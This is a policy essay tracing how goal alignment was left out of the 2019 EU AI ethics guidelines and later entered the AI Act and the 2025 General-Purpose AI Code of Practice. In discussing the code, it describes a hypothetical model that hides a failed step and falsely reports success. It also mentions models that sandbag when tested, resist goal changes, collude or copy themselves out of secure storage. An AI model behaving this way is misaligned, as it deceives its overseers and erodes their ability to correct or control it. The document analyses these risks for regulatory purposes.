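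The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was a consultation paper rather than a law. It listed the Guidelines' seven requirements and reported on a trial of their practical questions by more than 350 organisations. The feedback showed that existing law already covered several requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Officials could therefore choose among the seven by concentrating on what the law lacked. For high-risk systems only, they planned duties on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for recognising people at a distance.

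The officials also wanted to limit changes in the law to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". A duty to guarantee aligned goals would have failed that test, but the duty to record and test objectives might have passed.

The Commission was as confident about goals as the expert group had been about precise targets. It wrote that "Humans determine and programme the goals, which an AI system should optimise for", and gave the example of a self-driving car that works out "the most comfortable and safest drive". But hard braking is often safe though uncomfortable, so somebody has to decide how much comfort to give up for a little more safety, and the car will act on that decision even if it is a bad one.

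The White Paper also described how a system that learns in use can cause harm through patterns it finds in the data, even if its original design had no flaw. The Commission discussed this under bias and discrimination, as the expert group had.

In a footnote, the Commission came closer to goal alignment. It mentioned that developers of high-risk systems might have to keep a record of what the model is meant to optimise for. It also wanted developers to tell users the system's purpose and how accurately it could be expected to achieve it. If these rules had covered the broadband company's phone agent, an inspector could have compared the recorded target, "shorten calls", with the stated purpose, "fix faults". The Commission didn't propose this comparison, but its rules would have required most of the documents needed to make it.

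### A question about objectives in July 2020

In July 2020, the expert group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist arranged under the seven requirements. It is a revised version of the practical questions the group had been unable to test before the Guidelines came out. One question under robustness, for systems that continue to learn in use, is whether developers have considered what could go wrong if the system finds unusual ways to score well on its objective function, the numerical target it is trained towards.

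That is specification gaming, and the question describes it more clearly than anything in the Guidelines. Its scope is oddly narrow, since the boat that circled for points and the phone agent that hangs up both learned their behaviour in training. Still, fifteen months after the Guidelines, the group wrote a question about badly chosen objectives without adding a heading or mentioning superintelligence, which supports the view that it could have done so in 2019. It also means that Commission officials had access to the idea nine months before they proposed the AI Act.

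### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The officials could also have found it in the responses to the White Paper. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the Asilomar Principles, made ten recommendations in its *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* (2020). Several concerned products that keep learning after sale, such as an office-cleaning robot that adapts to each customer's building. The institute wanted regulators to recheck these products periodically, and makers to monitor them and have fewer legal defences if they caused harm. It also asked for more than two levels of risk, because companies would otherwise have a strong incentive to argue that their products fell just outside the high-risk class.

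Alignment came up twice, both times in support of another request. When it asked the Commission to count harms to society as well as to individuals, the institute warned that a system can do damage by achieving its goal too well, for example by maximising clicks. It quoted draft guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, which said that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". A government office had therefore described the problem in ordinary administrative language by January 2020, eight months after ministers adopted the OECD principles. The institute also suggested that a future lack of human control and of "predictable AI alignment with goals" might justify banning a very small class of systems.

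The closest it came to a requirement was a proposal that inspectors check high-risk systems for "loyalty", meaning that a system puts its user's interests first and reveals any conflicts. A related recommendation used the example of a mapping service that quietly steers drivers past a particular kind of restaurant so that more of them stop to eat. Such rules might have exposed a video recommender whose owner wants people to keep watching whether or not they enjoy it. But they are aimed at interests a company hides from its customers, and the broadband company's engineers chose a bad measure without hiding anything.

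None of the ten recommendations would have required developers in general to test whether a system's objective matched its purpose. Like the Cambridge researchers who commented on the Guidelines, the organisation most closely associated with value alignment had a direct chance to ask for this requirement but concentrated on other things.

### How much of the list became law

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act proposal set out technical duties for high-risk systems. These seven articles only partly match the seven requirements in the Guidelines.

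| Requirement in the Guidelines | Matching duty in Articles 9–15 | What those articles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: human oversight | Most of "agency", though another article bans some manipulative systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management; Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: data governance | Most of privacy, which data protection law already covered |
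| Transparency | Article 11: technical documentation; Article 12: record-keeping; Article 13: information for organisations using the system | Explanations for the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, in part: checks for bias in data | Accessibility and consultation of those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Nothing | The whole requirement |
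| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12, in part: records that an auditor can use | Redress for people who suffer harm |

Other parts of the proposal dealt with some of the missing items. It encouraged voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, accessibility, consultation and the diversity of development teams, and it required companies to report serious incidents. But it gave people harmed by an AI system no right to complain to a regulator.

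Goal alignment has no row in the table, but parts of the idea are scattered through the proposal. Article 9 required companies to define measures suited to a high-risk system's purpose, then test the system against them. Article 10 required them to state their assumptions about what the data were supposed to measure. An annex kept the White Paper's idea of recording what the system was designed to optimise for.

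Suppose a firm trains a hiring system on its managers' past decisions. These rules would have required the firm to write down its assumption that those decisions show who is a good candidate, an assumption that might be wrong. The firm would have had to test the system, but it could have chosen agreement with past decisions as the test. Nothing required a measure that had played no part in training, such as how well people performed after being hired. The firm would also have checked its own compliance, as would providers of most high-risk systems other than regulated products. The duties therefore covered perhaps half of what a good alignment clause would have demanded.

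### Why everything depended on the intended purpose

The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and placed heavy duties on high-risk systems. For some others, including chatbots, it required only that people be told they were dealing with a machine. It imposed no new duties on most systems. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing in the series EU Legislation in Progress, describes the proposal as focusing on specific uses of AI and their risks.

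The proposal classed a system as high-risk if it was a product that already needed an independent check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety part of one. A system was also high-risk if its intended purpose was on a list that included hiring, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and controlling borders. The proposal defined the intended purpose as the use the provider meant the system for, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Most of the duties fell on the provider, defined as whoever put the system on the market under their own name.

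This design came from product safety law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal explains that inspectors would check the AI in machinery, toys and medical devices as part of those products' existing safety checks. Product law relies on purpose because nobody can decide whether a thing is safe without knowing what people will do with it. A pacemaker's manufacturer states what the device is for, and inspectors test it for that use. The company that supplies the titanium doesn't have to state a purpose, because titanium is also used in other products, such as bicycles.

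That works because the pacemaker manufacturer can test titanium, whose properties are few, well understood and independent of what the supplier did years earlier. A language model is a much harder component to inspect. Its behaviour depends on training data that the buyer usually can't see, and a few hundred test questions reveal little about how it will respond to the next million.

### A language model with no stated use

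In June 2020, OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2, and invited them to try it on almost any task in English. By March 2021, a month before the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, the company counted more than 300 applications that used the model.

An official would have found no duty in the proposal that applied to GPT-3. It wasn't a banned practice or a safety component of a regulated product. Producing text was not on the list of high-risk uses, and OpenAI had not named any intended use that was. Articles 9 to 15 therefore didn't apply. They included a duty to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for systems that were already high-risk.

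Suppose a small software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the list, so the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and all seven articles apply to it. It must show that the training data are relevant and representative and explain what the system is designed to optimise for, even though it has never seen the data and another company designed most of the system. The proposal called on suppliers of ready-trained models to cooperate with the firm "as appropriate", which gave the firm little basis for demanding their help.

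The model also has an alignment problem that the firm can't fix in the model itself. It was trained to predict text that people have written, and people often write things that are untrue, so it may repeat a mistake because many people make it. All 300 applications inherit this tendency, and the company best placed to reduce it has no duty to do so.

Most of those applications would themselves have been subject to very light duties. A broadband company that used the model for customer support would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine. If the agent then got rid of customers as quickly as possible, that would not have breached Articles 9 to 15, because broadband support was not on the high-risk list.

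### The Council's texts of 2021 and 2022

Member state governments, which negotiate laws in the Council of the EU, saw that general-purpose systems didn't fit the draft Act, and they first responded by making the exemption explicit. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency dated 29 November, added an Article 52a on systems with general functions, such as answering questions or translating. Selling such a system would not by itself bring the seller under the Act. Anyone who used one for a purpose the Act covered would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties.

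There was a case for this, since a firm that ranks job applicants knows it is doing so, while the model's maker may not. The article also spared people who publish free software from answering for every use others make of it. But it made the company using the model responsible without ensuring that the company could meet its obligations. The drafters knew about text generators, since in the same document they added a mention of "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images.

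A year later the governments took nearly the opposite position. The text they adopted on 6 December 2022 covered general-purpose systems in Articles 4a to 4c. If such a system could be used for a high-risk purpose, its maker would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but only after the Commission had adapted those requirements in further rules, due within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. A maker would be exempt if, in good faith, it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. National ambassadors had agreed on the text in mid-November, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the governments were not simply reacting to the chatbot's fame.

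The December text would have closed much of the gap in who was covered. It would have done less to change the duties themselves, because a language model's maker would have faced an adapted version of the same seven articles, none of which imposed a duty concerning goals. Adapting them would also have been difficult, since Article 9 requires tests suited to the intended purpose, and a model offered for almost any task has no single purpose to test against. The governments left that problem to the Commission. The final Act of 2024 instead set separate rules for general-purpose models.

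### Whether the omission of 2019 caused the gap

The best argument that the omission affected the drafts of the AI Act is that the Commission plainly used the expert group's work. The White Paper says the Commission took the Guidelines into account in planning the new duties, and four of the seven requirements became duties with little change. The White Paper also asks for systems that "behave reliably as intended", which is almost the expert group's phrase.

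What happened to the "critical concerns" supports the same conclusion. The proposal banned some citizen scoring, required chatbots to be identifiable as machines and restricted the use of live facial recognition by police. It didn't cover autonomous weapons because it excluded military AI. The long-term risks were the only concern within the proposal's scope that led to no specific rule. Governments and campaigners were already arguing about citizen scoring and facial recognition, so the proposal might have included rules on both even without the Guidelines.

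The clearest textual link is to the OECD. The Commission's proposal defined AI using the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives" almost unchanged, and Slovenia kept it in November 2021. The governments dropped "human-defined" in December 2022, but they still treated the objectives as given. The frameworks' assumption that somebody has already taken care of the goals was therefore carried over into the drafts of the law.

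However, being on the list did not guarantee that a requirement would become law. Environmental well-being had the expert group's approval and strong political support. Von der Leyen had made the European Green Deal, a programme to cut emissions, a main aim of her presidency, and officials wrote in the White Paper that the environmental impact of AI systems needed due consideration throughout their lives. Yet none of the seven articles was devoted to it. Margrete Auken, a Danish Green member of the European Parliament, tried to reopen the question. Parltrack's *68 Amendments of Margrete AUKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes an amendment that would have put sustainability "at the core" of the framework. The final Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still lists environmental sustainability among the subjects for voluntary codes.

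The European Commission explained such choices in its memorandum by saying that it had kept only requirements that were strictly necessary to protect safety and fundamental rights and that other laws didn't already cover. Goal alignment might have met this test better than the environmental requirement did, since a system with the wrong objective can injure people directly and no other law dealt with the problem in general. An eighth requirement on goal alignment could therefore have been dropped before the first drafts of the Act, but the comparison doesn't show that it would have been.

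Requirements could also enter the draft Act from outside the list. Risk management systems, monitoring after sale and incident reports were familiar from product law, and the Commission would probably have included them even if the expert group had never met. Officials could have added a duty on objectives in the same way, using the question in ALTAI or the institute's comments. They didn't, which suggests that the missing heading was not the only obstacle, though a single question in a long checklist carries far less weight than one of seven headings.

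Two members of the expert group thought they had little influence. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, written two months after the White Paper, Metzinger and his fellow philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had prepared it without any direct input from the group, whose members learned of its publication from the press. They were disappointed, and their charge that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's proposals is hard to reconcile with the table above. They are more convincing about the Act's structure, because they attacked the idea of sorting AI into high-risk and low-risk sectors. They predicted that anything not clearly labelled high-risk could be smuggled into Europe and cause harm through some unexpected use.

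That structure is the strongest reason to doubt that the omission caused the gap for general-purpose models. Suppose the expert group had adopted an eighth requirement on goals, and the Commission had turned it into an extra article after Article 15. Like the seven articles before it, it would have bound only the providers of high-risk systems. The firm that ranks job applicants would have had to find an independent measure of a good hire, which would have been an improvement. OpenAI would still have had no obligations for GPT-3, and the broadband company would have had none for its phone agent. Transparency and robustness were on the list in 2019, and the articles on them didn't cover GPT-3 either.

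An eighth requirement could have closed the gap only by changing how the Commission classified AI. Officials who had to write an article on a system's goals might have noticed that a model has tendencies before anyone chooses a use for it, and that use was therefore the wrong basis for classification. But the process duty would have encouraged them to keep classifying by use, because it also requires a stated purpose, which GPT-3 lacked.

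### Records that could settle the question

The best evidence would be the Commission's internal drafts from the second half of 2019 to April 2021 and the comments its departments exchanged on them. If officials worked from a table of the seven requirements and asked whether to make each one law, a subject missing from the table was unlikely to be included, and the omission mattered more than the proposal's structure suggests. If they considered a duty on objectives and rejected it as impractical, they would probably have done so whatever the expert group had written. A note explaining why they left out environmental well-being would also help, because it would show how much being on the list improved a subject's chances of becoming law.

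The 1,215 responses to the White Paper consultation and the comments of the member states could show whether anyone asked for a general duty on goals. In October 2021 the Slovenian presidency invited governments to comment on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. The Council of the EU collected comments in a form that set out the proposal clause by clause, with space for remarks and new wording. Anyone with the completed forms could see whether a government commenting on Articles 9 to 15 wanted developers to check their objectives, and whether another government objected that the Guidelines had never included such a check.

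## What alignment duties looked like once they were written, 2023–2025

Between November 2023 and July 2025, alignment went from a neglected topic to something that named companies had agreed to assess. The OECD stopped assuming that people define every AI system's objectives. The EU finished the AI Act with separate rules for the most capable models, and a panel of experts wrote a code explaining how to follow them. These texts show that outsiders can check whether developers meet an alignment duty, as long as the duty is to look for misaligned goals and report the findings. None of the texts requires developers to prove that a model has the right goals.

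### The OECD drops "human-defined"

In November 2023 the OECD's member governments replaced the reference to human-defined objectives in their definition of AI with "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD explained the change in a March 2024 memorandum that sorts objectives by source. Some are explicit because a developer writes them into the system, as in a program that plays a game for points. Others are implicit in rules, as when a self-driving car that stops at red lights helps prevent accidents, though nobody programmed that aim into it. A language model's objective comes from the text it learns to imitate. Some objectives are not fully known in advance, such as those of a recommender that gradually learns what each user likes.

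The new wording is much better suited to systems that learn from examples. An official examining the hiring system that came to prefer men would now have a reason to ask what objective it had learned from the firm's past decisions. The definition still doesn't address whether that objective is a good one.

The final AI Act uses the same phrase, as the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* show. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. That difference is what went wrong with the broadband company's phone agent. So by 2024 EU lawmakers had stated the distinction that the expert group missed when it wrote about precise targets, but they used it only to explain what counts as an AI system and attached no duty to it.

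The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, citing the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI. It also cited safety concerns when it added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that misbehaves. But people can do this only if they notice the misbehaviour, and the phone agent's supervisor would not have noticed it.

### Capability instead of purpose

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by intended purpose, so it didn't cover a language model sold without one. The final Act keeps that method for most products but adds a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every developer of such a model must document it, with some exemptions for free and open-source models. Developers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm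 from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Since capability is hard to measure, the Act uses a stand-in. According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 51*, it presumes that a model has such capabilities if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer does. Engineers estimate that number with a simple formula:

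operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and learned from about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), so training it took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so even the model that revealed the gap in the 2021 proposal would not have been subject to the heavier duties unless the Commission had designated it individually.

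Anyone with the training records can do this calculation without agreeing on what the model is for. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the developer should notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. The developer may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models under* (2025) explains that this argument must rest on what the model can do.

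The Act's threshold is based on computing power, which is only a proxy for capability. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety part of the code wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They accepted that the threshold may have been right when it covered a handful of models, but warned that it might soon stop working. The Act allows the Commission to change it.

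Article 55 gives the companies above the threshold four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources. They must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its hardware from attack.

### Where the Act mentions alignment

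The term "alignment" appears in Recital 110, not in Article 55 itself. The recital lists systemic risks that developers might have to address, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes this concern to "international approaches", and the phrase matches the Bletchley Declaration word for word. Twenty-eight countries and the EU had signed that declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. EU lawmakers therefore seem to have taken the term from a diplomatic text about frontier AI and not from any European list of trustworthy properties.

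The Act still contains that list in recital 27, which recalls the 2019 Guidelines and repeats their seven requirements for trustworthy AI without adding an eighth. Goal alignment is not among them, but it appears in recital 110 in connection with the dangers of very capable models.

Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. Annex XI, which is binding, comes a little closer to an alignment duty. It requires developers of general-purpose models to record what a model is designed to optimise for, an idea that appeared earlier in the White Paper. Developers of models above the threshold must also describe how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". Here alignment means a stage of training in which engineers adjust how a model behaves. Developers must describe that work but need not show that it succeeded.

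### How a developer assesses loss of control

Thirteen independent experts wrote the more detailed rules, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with input from over 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 July 2025 (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Alignment comes up in one of the code's three chapters, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, had helped run the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers.

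Suppose a company has trained a model that does office work and writes software, and the model exceeds the threshold. At least two weeks before release, the company must approve a framework that explains how it will assess the model's risks and which ones it will accept.

The company then has to identify the risks. It draws up its own list, which must include weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters say that it may emerge from "misalignment with human intent or values", among other causes. A signatory must analyse this risk even if its engineers find it far-fetched, whereas in 2019 a few determined sceptics could get long-term risks moved into a footnote.

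By then, even organisations that sceptics had helped to found treated the subject as routine. In its analysis of the code, ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that Dignum founded with two other members of the expert group, listed loss of control as one of four categories needing particular attention.

When the company examines where its risks come from, it has to consider what the model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. A model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. Samwald and colleagues list ten propensities, beginning with "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values". Others include making things up, showing discriminatory bias, disregarding the law, resisting goal changes in harmful ways, and colluding with other AI systems.

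Separating intent from values helps with the question of whose wishes count. A phone agent that hangs up on callers might match a stingy owner's intent without matching human values. Under the code, a developer would have to consider both kinds of mismatch when looking for sources of systemic risk.

Next the company writes scenarios and tests the model against them. In one scenario, the model is updating a customer's software overnight and hides a failed step so that the job counts as finished. The company tests whether the model tends to do this by giving it 200 tasks that can't be completed. The model should report that it couldn't finish them, but in 24 cases (12%) it reports success. DeepMind's gridworlds used the same method, scoring the agent on a measure hidden from it.

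Samwald and colleagues also set standards for the tests. Results must be accurate, apply outside the test setting, and be repeatable by others. Testers must reduce the risk that a model detects it is being tested and behaves differently. They need enough time, which the drafters suggest is at least 20 working days in most cases. Where appropriate, they also need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

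The words "and/or" weaken these requirements. The company must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which a company in a hurry could read as permission to test only what its model can do. That reading is harder to defend because other passages require open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and a written description of the model's propensities.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to set measurable tiers for loss of control, defined by capability and, if it chooses, propensities. Suppose its next tier starts with models that can work unsupervised for a week, and this model can do so for only a day. The company must take the 12% into account, but it can still conclude that a model this limited won't escape anyone's control, and release it.

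That is a sensible way to treat systemic risk, because a harmful tendency in a weak model can't do much large-scale damage. But it lets the company lawfully sell a model it knows to be misaligned in some respect. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it cannot proceed and must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

### What the developer writes down

A company must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. The company explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report also includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did.

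The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank different kinds of principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The company has to disclose whose instructions take priority when a customer and a user want different things. A developer can say how a model should behave across all its uses, for example that it should admit when it has failed, without knowing what those uses will be. This solves the problem that GPT-2 would have posed for the process duty.

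To find misalignment, an auditor mostly needs a written specification and a set of test results. But Samwald and colleagues never expressly require the company to test the model against its own specification. They say only that evaluators should receive the specification where appropriate. Evaluators could therefore skip the comparison, though a good one would make it without being told to.

Once the model is on the market, the company must keep monitoring it and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. It has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The initial report must describe the chain of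 events, and the final report must analyze the root cause.

All these deadlines start when there is harm, or a breach that could lead to harm. If the model fakes success in a test and nobody is harmed, the company has no incident to report, but it may have to update its Model Report if the finding undermines its case for release.

The code's instructions were specific enough for outsiders to write an example framework, which nobody could have done from the phrase "behave as intended". METR's example, *Safety and Security Framework*, is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the code's third draft and covers loss of control alongside the other three risks.

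### Who signed

Signing the code was voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta had already refused, claiming that the code restricted innovation.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories by September 2026, down from 28 in an April 2026 copy. Eight little-known companies had disappeared from the list and one had joined. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any large Chinese developer was on the list.

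The safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and most of them signed, so the total number of signatories is weak evidence about alignment. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55, but has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta, which refused, must therefore still assess systemic risks, though it can argue about how.

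### Whether these are real obligations

Judged by the same four questions as the illustrative clauses for 2019, the three texts differ a good deal.

| | OECD principles, 2024 | Article 55 of the AI Act | Safety and security chapter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody legally | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of such models that sign |
| What evidence counts | Not stated | Evaluations, records of adversarial tests, incident reports | A framework, a Model Report with samples, incident reports with deadlines |
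| Can anyone show a breach? | Only by argument | Yes, if tests or reports are missing | Yes, for missing or late documents; harder for poor ones |
| Which products it reaches | All AI systems | Models above the threshold or designated by the Commission | The same models |

The code is strongest on naming who is responsible, which the 2019 list covered much more vaguely under "accountability." A company must assign risk management to particular executives, and the executive who monitors that work may not also run research or product development.

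The code's duties are hardest to enforce when they concern the quality of the work. An official can easily see that a Model Report is missing, that an incident report came a week late, or that a company never looked for an outside evaluator, but it is harder to prove that a test fell short of the "state of the art" or that a risk tier was not "appropriate". Key performance indicators might have helped by giving officials figures against which to measure compliance, but the March 2025 version dropped them and tightened the reporting duties instead, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

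This leaves a lot to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office has to enforce rules against definitions that the developers partly write themselves. Developers decide what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions affect the result, but developers need not disclose them as decisions. This criticism applies especially to alignment, because there is no agreed measure of how well a model's goals match what people want, and a company's choice of measure largely determines the result.

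The code partly protects against this by requiring different kinds of evidence. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, describes evaluation, documentation and incident reporting as a single pipeline, in which incidents show where the earlier tests fell short. Suppose the company reports that its model rarely hides failures, and then a hidden failure shuts down a hospital's computers. Officials could compare the root-cause analysis with the original test. But this check comes after the harm, and it won't catch a misaligned model that causes no serious incident.

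The duties in the code are much closer to the process duty than to the outcome duty. Developers have to state what they want from a model, look for where it falls short, and report what they find. Even in 2025, Bengio and his fellow experts did not ask anyone to certify that a model's goals match human values, so it was plainly right to leave out such a guarantee in 2019.

### When each duty applied

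| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The OECD's revised definition |
| May 2024 | The OECD's revised principles |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most duties delayed |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission can enforce them for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
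| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. Surprisingly, the duties connected with alignment took effect first, even though alignment was missing from the 2019 list of seven requirements. The high-risk duties, which grew largely out of that list, will reach hiring systems 28 months after Article 55 began to apply to frontier models.

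### Did waiting produce better duties?

Much of the code would have made no sense in 2019. Its provisions include examining a model's chain of thought, the reasoning some models write out before they answer, and watching for models that recognise a test and underperform on purpose. GPT-2, the most discussed language model of the time, could barely stay on topic for a page. No organisations like METR specialised in testing frontier models, and companies had not begun to publish specifications of how their models should behave. The code could also draw on safety policies that leading developers had adopted voluntarily since 2023.

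The main difference was that the experts of 2025 had a law to build on and real models to write about. Work on the code ran from the autumn of 2024 to July 2025, about as long as the expert group took over its Guidelines. An equally able panel with the same amount of time in 2018 would have had to guess at both the law and the models, and a detailed duty based on those guesses would probably have needed rewriting as soon as chatbots appeared.

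The case against waiting starts from the fact that the system was still unfinished when the duties took effect. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, notes that the code was due in May 2025 but arrived three weeks before the legal deadline. The code was itself a stopgap, which Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

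Basic questions stayed open even after that. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on what qualifies someone as an independent evaluator. In October 2026, more than a year after the duties began, the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still working out how to read the commitment on who manages risk. A critic can fairly say that Europe would have had better answers if it had started asking earlier. If companies had tested simple systems for specification gaming since 2019, they would have had years of records showing which second measures caught problems and which only gave the same result as the first.

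That argument assumes that a line in a voluntary text would have made companies do the testing, and the history of explicability gives reason to doubt it. The expert group made explicability a principle in 2019, but in 2025 Samwald and colleagues still listed a lack of explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk in large models. Naming the property evidently didn't guarantee that anyone could deliver it. The comparison is imperfect because explaining a large model may be harder than testing its behaviour, and nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without the principle.

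Alignment methods meanwhile advanced without official encouragement. OpenAI used learning from human comparisons to turn its language models into ChatGPT. Companies had good commercial reasons to do this work, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask. They had much less reason to develop tests that might show their models to be unsafe, or to share the results with a regulator. An early official text could therefore have made the most difference to testing and disclosure, though a binding rule or public funding would have done far more than a sentence in the Guidelines.

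For frontier models, then, waiting probably improved the duties and did less harm than critics suggest. But the drafters of 2019 deserve little credit for this, because they never decided to wait for better methods. Praising them because the 2025 code turned out well would be outcome bias, as would blaming them for a later accident.

The case for waiting is also much weaker for ordinary systems, since engineers could already have tested the phone agent and the video recommender in 2019. The AI Act's new duties begin at 10^25 training operations, and a phone agent trained on a few million calls falls far below that, as does a typical video recommender. Waiting brought no better alignment duty under the Act for such systems, because lawmakers wrote its alignment duties with only the largest models in mind.

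## What the rules still miss for frontier models, and how much of it goes back to 2019

By the end of 2026, the EU had binding duties for frontier models and a regulator that could enforce them. Its rules still missed several risks because of how the drafters had defined the categories. The most serious gap concerns models that a company is still testing or uses only in-house. It comes from product law, whose duties begin when something goes on sale, and an eighth requirement in the Guidelines would not have closed it. The omission of goal alignment in 2019 matters more for ordinary systems such as hiring software, whose makers still don't have to check that they chose the right objective.

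### High-risk systems and their standards

The high-risk duties will apply to hiring software from December 2027, with the same weakness as the 2021 proposal. A firm that trained its software on managers' past decisions can test it by checking how often it matches such decisions, even if the managers chose badly.

A defender of the Act can reply that a competent risk manager would question those decisions anyway. Some organisations must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template for this assessment, on which the Commission is taking comments until January 2027. The assessment could well reveal applicants whom the software wrongly rejects, but it covers harm to people rather than what the system selects for. The duty also falls mainly on public bodies, private providers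 of public services, banks and insurers, so most private employers won't have to do it.

The delay to these duties is unrelated to 2019. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for hiring would have applied. The underlying obligations did not change, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban began to apply on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

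Seven years after the Guidelines, lawmakers amended the Act to add a rule against an easily recognised harm, but left the testing duties unchanged. By then, the Act's own recital 12 said that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, and the Code of Practice had shown how to write a duty to look for misalignment. Each chance lawmakers had to add a check on objectives makes the 2019 list a weaker explanation for its absence.

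Technical standards will supply much of the detail. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers, so in practice the standard determines which tests are good enough. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects, which closely follow the Act's articles and do not include goals. The committees missed their original deadline in 2025, and the delay was a main reason for postponing the duties.

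The committees could still close much of the gap without a change in the law. Article 9 already requires tests suited to a system's purpose, and a standard could require at least one of them to use a measure from outside the training data. The engineers who write such standards are familiar with validation. It is unclear whether they will include this requirement, but nothing written in 2019 prevents them from doing so.

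### NIST's list of 2023

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

1. Valid and reliable
2. Safe
3. Secure and resilient
4. Accountable and transparent
5. Explainable and interpretable
6. Privacy-enhanced
7. Fair, with harmful bias managed

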